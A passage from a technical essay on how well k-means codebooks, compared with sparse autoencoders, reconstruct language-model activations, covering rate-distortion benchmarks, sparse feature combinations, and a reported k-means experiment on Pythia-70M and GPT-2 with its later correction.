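It also assumes that the data have a density in d dimensions. Activations made from yes/no features don't, because they form a finite set of points, so the error reaches zero at a finite K. Activations made from sparse features with continuous strengths don't either. If s features are active at once, the activations lie on C(n, s) separate pieces, each with only s dimensions. Boutoille and Pagès point out that K^(−2/d) is not the right rate for such distributions. Once every piece has many centroids, the error falls as K^(−2/s).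 For s = 5, it halves each time the number of centroids grows by a factor of 5.7.

Error falls at that faster rate only once the codebook has enough centroids to cover the combinations. Weidmann and Vetterli describe the same pattern for a signal that is usually zero and otherwise drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. At high bit rates, its error drops much faster per bit than an ordinary Gaussian signal's, because the added bits describe only the few nonzero values. But the encoder also needs bits to record where those values are. In *On the rate distortion function of Bernoulli Gaussian sequences*, Chang (2009) proved upper and lower bounds that nearly coincide for sparse signals when the permitted error is small, so an encoder can't avoid using most of the bits for positions. For k-means with five active features out of 1,000, recording the positions takes the 43 bits in the last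 row of the table above, or 8.25 trillion centroids.

### A benchmark for smaller codebooks

Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression shows that if a Gaussian quantity with variance σ² is encoded with b bits, the mean squared error is at least σ² × 2^(−2b), for any b. Each extra bit therefore divides this minimum error by four.

The message from a k-means codebook has log₂ K bits. If the data consist of r independent Gaussian directions with equal variance, the best allocation gives each direction an equal share, (log₂ K)/r bits. The unexplained fraction of the variance is then

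D/V = K^(−2/r)

For a codebook with K = 16,384, which has 14 bits to share out, the formula gives:

| Equal directions r | Bits per direction | Variance explained | Growth in K needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 86% | 32 times |
| 20 | 0.7 | 62% | 1,024 times |
| 100 | 0.14 | 18% | 10¹⁵ times |
| 512 | 0.027 | 4% | 10⁷⁷ times |

The last column is 2^(r/2), the factor by which K must grow to halve K^(−2/r). A larger codebook is a practical way to reduce the error with ten directions but not with 100, where halving the error would take more centroids than any training set has activations.

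Researchers can also use the formula backwards. If the distortion falls from D₁ to D₂ when the codebook grows from K₁ to K₂ centroids, the *effective dimension* is

r = 2 ln(K₂/K₁) / ln(D₁/D₂)

Here r is the number of equal Gaussian directions that would produce the same fall in error. For example, if a codebook four times as large reduces the unexplained variance from 50% to 45%, r is about 26. Setting K₁ = 1 and D₁ = V gives an effective dimension from a single score.

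### Unequal directions and reverse water-filling

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so giving every direction the same number of bits is wasteful. Shannon's theory gives the best allocation for Gaussian data, called *reverse water-filling*. It sets a common error level θ and gives each direction with variance above θ just enough bits to reduce its error to θ. The other directions get no bits, so their error equals their variance.

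For example, a codebook of eight centroids has three bits to divide among three directions with variances 16, 4 and 1. With θ = 1, the strongest direction receives two bits, the next receives one and the weakest receives none. This leaves an error of 1 in each direction, since 16 × 2^(−4) and 4 × 2^(−2) both equal 1. The total error is 3 out of a total variance of 21, so the codebook explains at most 86% of the variance. If the same total variance were spread equally over the three directions, it would explain at most 75%.

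Yes/no features of unequal strength behave the same way. If one of two fair features has strength 3 and the other has strength 1, a codebook with two centroids explains 90% of the variance without representing the weaker feature.

Unequal variances also make later improvements harder than early ones. Suppose the variances of the directions fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Under reverse water-filling, 16,384 centroids assign bits to only 11 directions and leave 10% of the variance unexplained. Squaring the number of centroids, to 268 million, adds ten more directions and still leaves 5.5%. Pagès gives the general law for Gaussian data with infinitely many directions whose variances fall as 1/jᵇ, with b greater than 1. With K centroids, the error falls as 1/(log K)ᵇ⁻¹, which is slower than any power of K.

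In this example, the effective dimension r is about 8 when estimated from the score at 16,384 centroids alone, but about 32 when estimated from the fall in error between the two codebooks. A single good score mostly reflects the strong directions, so the change in error between two codebook sizes is better evidence about the remaining structure.

### Yes/no features can beat the Gaussian figure

K^(−2/r) is a lower limit on the error for Gaussian data, but only a benchmark for other data. Gaussian signals are the hardest to compress among all signals with a given variance if the encoder can work on long blocks, so other data can have less error than the formula gives. For example, two fair features form the four corners of a square. With K = 4 and r = 2, the formula gives an error of 25% of the variance, but a codebook with one centroid at each corner has no error.

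With 100 fair yes/no features, there is less room to beat the benchmark, which is 17.6% at 16,384 centroids. Splitting on 14 features explains 14%. A result in *An Entropic Proof of Chang's Inequality* (Impagliazzo, Moore and Russell, 2012) leads to a cap on what any codebook of this size can explain.

1. Consider one group of activations containing a share α of the 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely patterns. Let qᵢ be the fraction of the group in which feature i is on. The centroid differs from the overall mean by qᵢ − ½ in direction i, so using it instead of the overall mean reduces the group's mean squared error by Σ(qᵢ − ½)².
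2. Entropy measures the uncertainty about which pattern a random draw will produce. For a random pattern from the group it is 100 ln 2 − ln(1/α). This can't exceed the sum of the entropies of the separate features.
3. The entropy of a yes/no feature with probability q is at most ln 2 − 2(q − ½)². Combining this with the previous step gives 2Σ(qᵢ − ½)² ≤ ln(1/α).
4. The average of ln(1/α) over K groups, weighted by their size, is at most ln K. So the codebook can remove at most ½ ln K from the total variance, which is 100/4 = 25.

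For K = 16,384 the cap is 4.85/25, or 19.4%.

K centroids can explain at most (2 ln K)/n of the variance of n fair features, and splitting explains (log₂ K)/n. The ratio of the two is always 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, so no arrangement of centroids can beat splitting by more than 39%. Some arrangements do beat it, including one based on the Golay code. This error-correcting code is a set of 4,096 patterns of 23 bits in which any two patterns differ in at least seven places. If these patterns define the groups, the codebook explains 56.5% of the variance of 23 fair features, compared with 52.2% for splitting on 12 of them.

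Sparse features obey a similar cap. If n features with orthogonal unit directions are on independently with probability p, a codebook of K centroids can explain at most

(1 − 2p) ln K / [n p (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/p)]

of the variance. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.005, an average of five features are active. The cap is 26% for 1,000 centroids and 49% for 499,500, while the construction explains about 20% and 40%. Better coverings can gain something, but they can't avoid the exponential cost.

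The Gaussian benchmark is far too low for these sparse features. For 1,000 equally strong directions, it gives 1.4% of variance explained at K = 1,000, but the actual figure is at least fourteen times higher. Judged by that figure alone, the features would have an effective dimension of about 62. Reverse water-filling selects the same directions for every input, whereas a codebook of sparse combinations can describe different directions for different inputs.

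Under the linear superposition hypothesis, the number of features active at once, s, is a better guide to how much variance k-means explains than the number of dimensions. A layer with 512 dimensions therefore need not match the 4% in the last row of the Gaussian table. If the features are equally strong, one centroid per feature explains about 1/s of the variance. The sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 described earlier had 25,000 entries, with 65 active at once. If those entries were equally strong yes/no features, one centroid for each would explain about 1.5% of the variance.

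### Measured k-means cost on Gaussian data

Shannon's formula can also underestimate k-means's error. Only an encoder that compresses many activations together can reach the formula's limit, and k-means encodes them one at a time. Liberty, Padaki and Ingber (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Provably Near-Optimal PQ in the Extended Zador Model*. They ran k-means with 256 centroids on a million Gaussian samples and tested it on 200,000 new ones. They used 4, 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and eight patterns of unequal variance, each at several strengths.

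Reverse water-filling gave a distortion 6% to 35% below the measured value, with the largest gaps when there were few dimensions. Zador's formula, after calibration on data with equal variances, was nearly right for mildly unequal variances but up to 14% too high for very unequal ones in four dimensions, partly because it includes every direction, while k-means in practice ignores weak ones. Liberty and colleagues combined the two formulas by letting weak directions drop out and correcting for the inefficiency of k-means at low bit rates. The combined formula was within 2.3% of the measured distortion in every case.

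They also fitted a curve to measurements on equal directions, covering up to 256 dimensions. Converting it to variance explained gives this comparison for K = 256:

| Equal directions | Benchmark, 1 − K^(−2/r) | Measured k-means |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 68% |
| 16 | 50% | 42% |
| 32 | 29% | 23% |
| 128 | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| 256 | 4.2% | 3.1% |

In 256 dimensions the formula's distortion is about 1% too low, but the variance explained is a quarter less than the benchmark. Nearly all the variance is unexplained, so a small relative error in the distortion becomes a large one in the variance explained. The measurements don't show how large the correction is at 16,384 centroids.

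Liberty and colleagues also warn that the result that Gaussian data are the worst case doesn't apply to k-means with a fixed number of centroids and a finite training set. So a score above the benchmark isn't necessarily surprising, and a score below it doesn't prove that the data are harder than Gaussian.

### The cost of learning centroids from finite data

The formulas so far assume that the centroids are the best possible ones for the true distribution. In practice, k-means has to estimate them from N samples. Canas, Poggio and Rosasco (2018), in *Learning Manifolds with K-Means and K-Flats*, combine known results into a bound on the error for new data. Up to logarithmic factors,

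D ≤ C × (√(Kd/N) + K^(−2/d))

where C does not depend on K or N. The term K^(−2/d) is the approximation error that would remain with unlimited data. The term √(Kd/N) is the statistical error, which grows with K because each centroid has fewer samples to learn from. In high dimensions the approximation error falls very slowly, so a larger codebook can increase the bound.

Canas and colleagues also derive a rate for data on a smooth d-dimensional surface. If K grows with N at a suitable pace, their bound on the error falls as N^(−1/(d+2)). With d = 20, halving the bound requires about four million (2²²) times as much data.

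Canas and colleagues ran simulations to test whether the actual error rises with K as the upper bound does, since nobody knew whether the statistical term was tight. They drew points from a sphere in 20-dimensional space, ran k-means 20 times for each K and kept the best solution. With small training sets, the error on held-out points fell sharply at first and then rose as they added means. With larger training sets, it only fell. Images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset gave similar results.

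Their smallest example shows how adding a centroid can increase the error on new data. It has two training points, drawn at random from a sphere of radius 1 in about 100 dimensions. These two points and any new point from the sphere are almost certainly close to perpendicular to each other. With two centroids, k-means puts one on each training point, and a new point is at a squared distance of about 1 + 1 = 2 from either. With one centroid, k-means uses the midpoint of the two training points, which has squared length ½, so the new point is at a squared distance of about 1 + ½ = 1.5. Adding the second centroid therefore reduces the training error to zero but raises the error on new data by about a third. A centroid at the centre of the sphere would do better than both, with an error of 1.

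The extra error comes from noise in the averages. Suppose the groups are fixed in advance, each with variance W around its true mean, and each centroid is the average of m training samples. Then the expected squared error is about W(1 + 1/m) on new data and W(1 − 1/m) on the training data. A codebook of 16,384 centroids trained on 8 billion activations has nearly half a million samples per centroid, so the extra error is negligible, but it becomes serious when the number of centroids K approaches the number of training samples N.

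### Combinations absent from the training data

k-means places centroids only at averages of training activations, so it has no way to build a centroid for a combination it never received. Suppose that, in the example with two features, the training data contain (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) but never (1, 1). Three centroids give zero training error. When (1, 1) appears in new data, the nearest centroid is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and one active feature is missing from the reconstruction. A sparse dictionary with the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs the new activation exactly by adding them.

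With a thousand features and five active at once, nearly every new activation has a combination of features that did not appear in training. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a codebook stores each of 10 million training activations as its own centroid. A new activation will usually share three of its five features with about six of them, and will hardly ever share four with any. The nearest centroid therefore lacks two of the right features and includes two wrong ones, which gives a squared error of 4 out of a total variance of 4.975.

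For the same 10 million activations, the constructed codebooks compare with this one as follows:

| Centroids | Training activations per centroid | Explained in training | Explained on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, one per feature | 10,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 499,500, one per pair | 20 | 43% | 37% |
| 10 million, one per activation | 1 | 100% | 20% |

The largest codebook has a perfect training score but does no better on new data than one with a ten-thousandth as many centroids. Each centroid in the small codebook is the mean of many activations that share one feature but differ in the other four, so it contains very little of any of those four. Each centroid in the largest codebook is a single stored activation, which includes four specific other features that may be wrong for a new input. In this example, omitting an active feature adds 1 to the squared error, while replacing it with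 a wrong one adds 2.

More data would reduce the error only slowly. With 8 billion stored activations, the nearest one usually shares four features with the new activation, and the codebook explains about 60% of the variance. One centroid per triple of features would explain nearly the same amount with 166 million centroids, each averaged over about 48 samples. One centroid per quadruple isn't feasible because it would take five times as many centroids as there are training activations.

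A sparse dictionary needs far less data because it can learn a feature from every combination that includes it. Among 10 million activations, each of the 1,000 features is active about 50,000 times and each pair of features about 200 times, but any particular combination of five has only about one chance in 825,000 of appearing.

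## When few combinations occur and a one-hot code is enough

In the examples so far, every set of five features out of 1,000 was equally likely. Real text is more restrictive, as the example of Python code and sonnets suggested. If a few thousand combinations make up nearly all inputs, k-means can store them all, even when the network builds every activation by addition.

### The effective number of combinations

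A plain count gives the same weight to a combination that occurs once in a billion inputs and to one that occurs once in a hundred. Entropy takes the frequencies into account. If the set of active features S has probability p(S), its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(S) log₂ p(S)

and the *effective number of combinations* is 2^H. This equals the plain count when all the combinations that occur are equally likely, and is smaller otherwise. For example, two fair yes/no features that agree on 90% of inputs have four combinations but an entropy of only 1.47 bits, so the effective number is 2.8.

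The entropies of independent features add up, so 20 independent features that are each on half the time have 20 bits of entropy and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 effective combinations. If each text instead belongs to one of 50 equally likely contexts, and each context fixes all 20 features in its own pattern, only 50 combinations occur. If each context fixes 17 features and leaves three free, 50 × 2³ = 400 combinations occur.

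The table compares the three cases for features with perpendicular directions, equal strength and an overall frequency of one half. The limits in the first row come from the entropy cap in the previous section.

| 20 features | Effective combinations | Explained by 50 centroids | Explained by 400 centroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 1,048,576 | at most 39% | at most 60% |
| 17 fixed by context, 3 free | 400 | at least 85% | 100% |
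| all fixed by context | 50 | 100% | 100% |

In all three cases the activations are sums of the same 20 feature directions, so a perfect k-means score in the last row doesn't refute linear representation. A sparse autoencoder also couldn't easily recover the 20 features in that case, because the sparsity penalty would favour 50 entries with one active at a time over 20 entries with about ten active.

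### Mutual exclusion and hierarchy

A token that names a day of the week names only one, so seven yes/no features for the days produce seven combinations on these tokens, rather than the 128 possible if the features varied independently. k-means needs seven centroids and a sparse dictionary needs seven entries, so the sparse code has no advantage.

A compositional code regains its advantage once the day combines with another feature. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found a small example in a sparse autoencoder trained on the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Seven of its entries each responded to one day of the week, and an eighth activated when the token had no leading space. These eight entries cover 14 combinations, and a one-hot code would need a separate centroid for each.

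Hierarchy also removes combinations. "Golden retriever" implies "dog", which implies "animal", so these three features have four possible combinations instead of eight. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds both restrictions into artificial activations for testing sparse autoencoders. Most of its features belong to 128 trees, in which each feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, and at most one of the four can be active at a time.

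Each tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features. The active ones always form a path down from the root, so a tree has 86 possible states, including the state with nothing active. If any combination of features could be active, there would be 2⁸⁵ states, or about 4 × 10²⁵. A one-hot code for a single tree therefore needs about as many entries as a sparse code. However, several trees can be active at once, and 128 trees allow up to 86¹²⁸ combinations, or about 4 × 10²⁴⁷. Exclusion and hierarchy help k-means only if they extend across nearly all the features, not just within small groups.

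Sparse autoencoders also merge features that occur together. *Broken Latents* describes *absorption*, in which a single entry represents both "dog" and "animal" whenever a dog is present, because training favors one active entry over two. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows in a simplified model that such merging can reduce the error at a fixed number of active entries, by an amount that depends on how often the features occur together.

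Suppose feature A is present, feature B accompanies it with probability p, and the code may use only one entry. If the features have perpendicular directions of length 1, an entry for A alone has a mean squared error of p, and an entry for A + B has an error of 1 − p. Merging the two features is therefore better when p exceeds one half. k-means can use the average, A + pB, which has a lower error than either, p(1 − p).

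### Heavy-tailed frequencies

Even if a million combinations occur, most inputs may use a small fraction of them. Under *Zipf's law*, which word frequencies roughly follow, the k-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/k. For a million combinations the frequencies add up to 1 if

p(k) = 1/(14.39 k)

because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/1,000,000 is about 14.39. Adding up the commonest K gives the share of inputs that a codebook covers when it has one centroid for each of them:

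| Combinations stored | Inputs covered |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 52% |
| 4,096 | 62% |
| 16,384 | 71% |
| 32,768 | 76% |
| 65,536 | 81% |
| 262,144 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

Each doubling of the number of centroids increases the share of inputs covered by about 4.8 percentage points (ln 2/14.39). The first thousand centroids cover half of the inputs, but going from 71% to 91% takes 16 times as many centroids.

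The effective number of combinations here is about 10,900, yet a codebook of 16,384 entries misses 29% of inputs. Entropy depends on the average of log p(S), so it can be low even when many inputs belong to a long tail. The effective number estimates the required codebook size well only when the combinations have similar frequencies.

Single features seem to have heavy-tailed activity. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ranked autoencoder entries by their mean squared activation, which fell roughly as a power law with exponents of 1.03 to 1.27 in the middle of the range and faster in the tail. But heavy-tailed features don't make the combinations Zipfian. With 1,000 independent features, of which five are active on average, the effective number of combinations is about 47 trillion if all the features are equally common. If their frequencies follow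 Zipf's law, so that the most common is active in 67% of inputs and the hundredth in 0.7%, the number falls to about 5.6 billion, which is still far too many for k-means. A short codebook needs dependence between features as well as unequal frequencies.

### Covered inputs and explained variance

A codebook that covers 71% of inputs may explain much more or much less than 71% of the variance. An input without its own centroid still gets the nearest one, which may have most of the right features. If all inputs are equally far from the overall mean, and the nearest centroid halves the squared error for uncovered inputs, the codebook explains 86% of the variance.

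But rare combinations may also lie farther from the mean. If the uncovered inputs are twice as far from the mean as the others, and their nearest centroid is no closer to them than the mean is, the same codebook explains only 38% of the variance. k-means would then produce a different codebook, because it minimises squared error rather than the number of missed inputs. It would move some centroids from common combinations near the mean to rare ones far away.

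### One dominant feature

A short codebook can also score well with trillions of equally likely combinations if one feature is much stronger than the rest. Suppose an activation contains one of 10,000 equally likely token directions at strength 4.5, plus five of 1,000 context features at strength 1, with all the token and context directions perpendicular to each other. This gives about 8 × 10¹⁶ combinations, but a codebook with one centroid per token explains 80% of the variance without showing which context features are active.

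Token identity is plausibly such a feature. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) compared activations from 38,000 prompts with the activations for single tokens without context. The two pointed in very similar directions at every layer they tested, and the prompt's own last token was often close to the best match. They estimated that 35% to 45% of the entries in a widely used autoencoder for GPT-2 Small mostly reconstructed common single tokens. They then gave the autoencoder a table with one vector per token and added the token's vector to each reconstruction. This table is a one-hot code for the token. With it, the autoencoder reached the same error with about 25% fewer active entries.

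Their similarity measure is the cosine of the angle between two activations, which can be high even when the token explains no variance. Suppose all activations share a mean vector of length 10, and two of them deviate from it by 3 in directions perpendicular to the mean and to each other. The cosine between these two activations is 100/109, or about 0.92, but neither deviation helps predict the other.

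*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) measured variance directly, but for the next token rather than the current one. It grouped activations from a layer near the output of 14 language models by the token that came next in the text. In 13 of the models, between 79% and 91% of the variance lay within these groups, so one centroid per next token would explain only 9% to 21%. The shares were similar with about 500 distinct tokens and with about 25,000. The identity of the next token is therefore not the dominant feature in these layers, but this result doesn't show how much variance the current token explains.

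The current token did matter in experiments reported in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), where a transformer had to infer a hidden task from its context. Late in the context, the task and the current token together accounted for most of the variance, especially in the later layers. A codebook with one centroid for each task-token pair would do well there. The result may not carry over to ordinary text, which doesn't come with a short list of tasks.

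### How freely features combine in language models

Researchers can't observe a model's true features, so they usually count how often the entries of a sparse autoencoder are active together. The average over all pairs depends only on the number of entries and how many are active at once, so the evidence is in how pairs differ from that average. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on the small language model Pythia-160M, with 16,384 entries and 40 active on each token. Forty active entries make 780 pairs out of 134 million, so the average pair is active together on one token in 172,000, however strongly the entries depend on each other.

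Clarke and colleagues compared how often each pair of entries occurred together with how often they would if the two were independent. In autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b, many pairs occurred together much less often than expected, and some more often. After they removed the weaker links between entries, most entries had no links left and a small fraction formed clusters. Wider autoencoders had fewer and smaller clusters.

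This suggests that features neither combine freely nor occur only in fixed combinations, but it doesn't prove it, because the number of entries without links depends on the threshold for removing links. A wider autoencoder might also replace two entries that are often active together with a single entry for their combination, which would lower the measured co-occurrence without any change in the language model.

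Some features are grouped by document type. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that autoencoder features that fire in the same documents also tend to point in similar directions, with code and mathematics features forming one "lobe". This grouping reduces the number of combinations across contexts but leaves open how many occur within one. Other evidence suggests that features can recombine. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes groups of features for entities and for relations. When the researchers manipulated one group of each kind together, the model's answers reflected both changes. The model can therefore process combinations that the researchers assembled, but this doesn't show how many of them occur in text.

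Correlations also affect the directions of features, which changes how much variance common combinations contain. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders to compress lists of the words in passages of Wikipedia. Months that often occur in the same passages got neighbouring directions, forming a circle, and the direction for "Christmas" pointed towards the one for "December". Costa and Tolooshams had some autoencoders whose encoder and decoder weights could differ, and in these, pairs of features that were often and strongly active together also tended to have directions with positive inner products.

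K-means looks better when features that occur together have aligned directions. Suppose two features are each on half the time, and always together. The variance is 0.5 if their directions are perpendicular and 0.75 if their inner product is ½, and two centroids explain all of it in either case. A small codebook can then capture a larger share of the variance than it could if the features were independent.

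Whether features exclude one another also depends on how much text an activation represents. A single token names one month, but a passage can mention several, so an activation that summarises a passage can contain combinations of months that never occur in an activation representing only the current token.

Some combinations may have a direction of their own. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits the average activation for a word in a grammatical class, such as "walk" as a verb, into a part for the word, a part for the class and a remainder specific to the pair. The remainder was consistently present in six pretrained language models and grew across the layers. A sparse dictionary needs extra entries to represent it, whereas a centroid for "walk as a verb" already includes it.

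The remainder can also arise when a combination has no special meaning. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial language in which word and class effects added up. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer learned a detectable remainder in 45% of runs, against 5% expected by chance. In the widest networks, however, the remainder typically made up only about 0.6% of the measured structure.

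Studies of clusters also give mixed evidence. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) found clusters of punctuation marks and stop words in the activations of earlier language models. The main directions within these clusters carried information about sentence structure, which resembles the case of 50 contexts with three free features. A centroid can identify the cluster, but describing an activation's position within it takes more centroids or a local correction, such as the one in a mixture of factor analyzers.

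*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) clustered tokens by how parts of small Pythia models respond to shifts in the data, rather than by activations. About half of the 510 clusters matched an autoencoder feature that was active on at least 80% of the cluster's tokens. Most tokens in a matched cluster therefore share a feature, but they may differ in many others.

Finding clusters with k-means is weak evidence, because k-means divides any cloud of points. When Abrahao replaced the average activations for different next tokens with random Gaussian points of the same covariance, k-means separated them nearly as well. The real data exceeded this baseline only by a factor of 1.1 to 1.75.

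### What happens to rare combinations

A codebook fitted to common combinations represents a rare combination as the most similar common one. Suppose one combination makes up 1% of inputs, another makes up 0.01%, and they share a centroid. The centroid lies 1/101 of the way from the common combination to the rare one. The squared error is therefore about 98% of the squared distance between the two for the rare inputs, and almost zero for the common inputs. Averaged over all inputs, sharing the centroid adds only about one ten-thousandth of that squared distance to the distortion, so separating the two combinations would improve the k-means objective very little.

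Dooms and Wilhelm found a similar effect in the GPT-2 autoencoder. Its reconstruction error was higher for rarer tokens. The most common tokens had their own entries, but less common ones shared entries with tokens of similar meaning. *Position* (2025) used synthetic data with 50,000 clusters whose frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law, and found that the size of the dictionary relative to the distribution largely determined which features an autoencoder could learn consistently.

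The networks of Prieto and colleagues also relied on common combinations. They reconstructed "Beatles" fairly well in passages that contained related words, but hardly at all when the word appeared alone, so a test on typical passages wouldn't reveal the failure.

Variance explained can also stay high when a codebook fails on rare combinations. If a codebook explains 90% of the variance on 99% of inputs and none on the remaining 1%, and all inputs are equally far from the mean, its overall score is 89.1%. If a feature is on once in 10,000 inputs at strength 1, and the total variance is about 5, leaving it out of every centroid lowers the score by only 0.002 percentage points. Reporting the error separately for common and rare combinations would show both failures, but for a language model this requires an independent way to identify the combinations.

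## How well k-means reconstructs language model activations

In early 2025 Stefan Heimersheim compared k-means with sparse autoencoders on activations from Pythia-70M, a small open language model. K-means explained 72% to 87% of the variance. If the variance had been spread equally over all 512 dimensions, 16,384 centroids would have explained about 4%.

### The experiment on Pythia-70M

Heimersheim collected activations after layers 3 and 4 while the model read 128-token passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. He trained codebooks of 4,096 and 16,384 centroids on 100,000 or 1 million activations and tested them on 100,000 others. The autoencoders had the same numbers of entries and came from the suite that accompanies *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark that uses the same text and passage length.

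| Code | Active entries | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 72–87% |
| Top-1 code built from the centroids | 1 | slightly more than k-means |
| Standard ("vanilla") autoencoders | many | similar to k-means |
| Principal components plus k-means | components + 1 | similar to vanilla autoencoders |
| Better autoencoders | many | often above 90% |

For the top-1 code, Heimersheim subtracted the mean activation, scaled every centroid to length 1, and picked the centroid that had the largest inner product with the activation. This is a TopK autoencoder with one active entry. Letting the coefficient vary improved reconstruction only slightly, so k-means's fixed coefficient is not the main source of its error.

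The fourth code begins with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions that contain the most variance. Heimersheim removed between 1 and 500 of these components from the activations, clustered the remainder, and kept the total number of stored vectors fixed. The components are active on every token, so only the clustering part of this code is one-hot. PCA alone reconstructs the activations perfectly with all 512 components, but then each token has 512 active entries.

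When he plotted variance explained against the number of active entries on a logarithmic scale, the results for k-means and the autoencoders fell roughly on one line. He also skimmed the top examples for some clusters and found related words or contexts, much like those in the top examples for autoencoder entries.

This was a weekend project, and two details of the published script affect the scores in opposite directions. The first lowers them. The script fits 16,384 centroids to 100,000 training activations, so each centroid averages only about six samples. By the formula for noisy averages given earlier, this raises the error on new data by about 16%, so a score of 72% would be about 76% with exact group means. With a million samples, the effect would nearly disappear.

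The other detail favours k-means. The script shuffles individual tokens before splitting them into training and test sets, so both sets come from the same passages. In the run with 100,000 training tokens, there are 3,000 passages, and each test token shares its passage with about 33 training tokens on average. A codebook could therefore score better than it would on unseen documents, though nobody has measured by how much.

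### The correction

Heimersheim originally wrote that k-means explained up to 90% of the variance and that only autoencoders with more than 100 active entries matched it. Josh Engels tried to reproduce the result and got 60% on Pythia. The same attempt gave 72% with Heimersheim's formula.

Engels noticed that the formula computed the total variance without subtracting the mean activation, which makes the total too large and the unexplained fraction too small. Fixing this barely changed Heimersheim's own scores. Engels and Adam Karvonen, who co-wrote *SAEBench*, also helped find a larger problem. The autoencoder scores used the average of ratios described earlier, while the k-means scores used the standard definition of variance explained. Heimersheim then recomputed everything with the standard definition, which gave the 72% to 87%.

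The choice of definition matters most when a few tokens lie very far from the mean. Suppose the first token of each 128-token passage has 100 times the squared distance from the mean that the other tokens have. If a codebook reconstructs these first tokens perfectly and removes half the error on the rest, the standard definition gives 72% and the average of ratios gives 50%. Heimersheim's script includes the first position, whereas *SAEBench* masks the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text.

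### The replication on GPT-2

Engels also tested GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions. A k-means codebook of 3,072 centroids explained about 87% of the variance, and an autoencoder with 32 active entries explained about 95%, so k-means left about 2.6 times as much variance unexplained. In an earlier attempt, a TopK autoencoder with four active entries had done about as well as k-means.

Engels assigned each activation directly to its nearest centroid, which gives k-means its best possible score for a given codebook. He called these quick results and had not yet checked his code thoroughly. Still, in both experiments, a codebook of a few thousand vectors explained most of the variance in a small model's activations.

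### Effective dimension

The Gaussian benchmark introduced earlier converts a score into an effective dimension, r = 2 ln K / ln(V/D).

| Model | Centroids K | Variance explained | Effective dimension r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, lowest score | 4,096 or 16,384 | 72% | 13 or 15 |
| Pythia-70M, highest score | 4,096 or 16,384 | 87% | 8 or 10 |
| GPT-2 | 3,072 | 87% | 8 |

All the results are far below the two models' 512 and 768 dimensions. The conversion probably makes them slightly too high, because k-means does somewhat worse than the Gaussian benchmark. For example, in measurements by Liberty and colleagues, 256 centroids explained 42% of the variance of 16 equal directions, which the formula would convert to about 20.

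Unequal variances, clusters and sparse combinations can all produce an effective dimension of 10, so activations with that effective dimension need not lie in a ten-dimensional space.

### Unequal variances

The simplest explanation for the k-means scores on Pythia is that some directions have much more variance than others. If the variances of 512 Gaussian directions fall as 1/j^1.5, the strongest direction has 40% of the total variance, and reverse water-filling allows 16,384 centroids to explain about 73%. If they fall as 1/j², the figures are 61% and about 90%. A smooth decline between these two would therefore account for the scores without any clusters or sparse features.

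Variance in real models can be distributed much more unequally. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single principal component contained 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The cause is *massive activations*, very large values in a few coordinates at certain token positions, often the first. Leaving out the first position reduced the component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

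When one component dominates the variance, almost any code can look accurate. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the first component. A dominant component would also raise the variance explained by k-means, as in the earlier example with one dominant feature.

This also limits how far the explanation applies to Heimersheim's data. With 4,096 centroids, k-means can divide a single line very finely, so its score should be at least about as high as the first component's share of the variance. A score of 72% therefore means that the first component had at most about 72% of the variance in that layer. Pythia-70M was one of Delisle and Tan's ten models. The lowest shares they found were 70% and 78%, both in Gemma models, so Pythia-70M's share must have been at least 78%. They used different text and a different layer,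 so their figure doesn't necessarily apply to his experiment.

The results for GPT-2 disagree even more. Delisle and Tan found 97% of its variance in one component, but Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, needed 256 components to explain 74.5% at layer 7. Engels's 87% is also too low if one component holds 97% of the variance, unless he averaged the ratios token by token. The three groups were evidently not measuring the same distribution, likely because they differed in scaling or in how they treated extreme tokens.

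A k-means score is therefore hard to interpret on its own. To see how much of the score comes from a few strong directions, researchers could also report the share of variance explained by the first few principal components and repeat the test without the first token position.

### Token identity

The current token could also explain much of the variance, as in the earlier example where one centroid per token explained 80%. Heimersheim's codebooks were large enough to give each common token its own centroid. If token frequencies follow Zipf's law and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, the 4,096 most common tokens make up 78% of a text, and the 16,384 most common make up 90%.

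The evidence from GPT-2 described earlier makes this plausible, and Dooms and Wilhelm found similar signs in a larger model. They replaced activations in Pythia-1.4B with reconstructions by a TopK autoencoder with 50 active entries, which made the model's predictions worse. They then repeated the test with their token table added. The increase in the model's loss was smaller at each of the three layers they tested:

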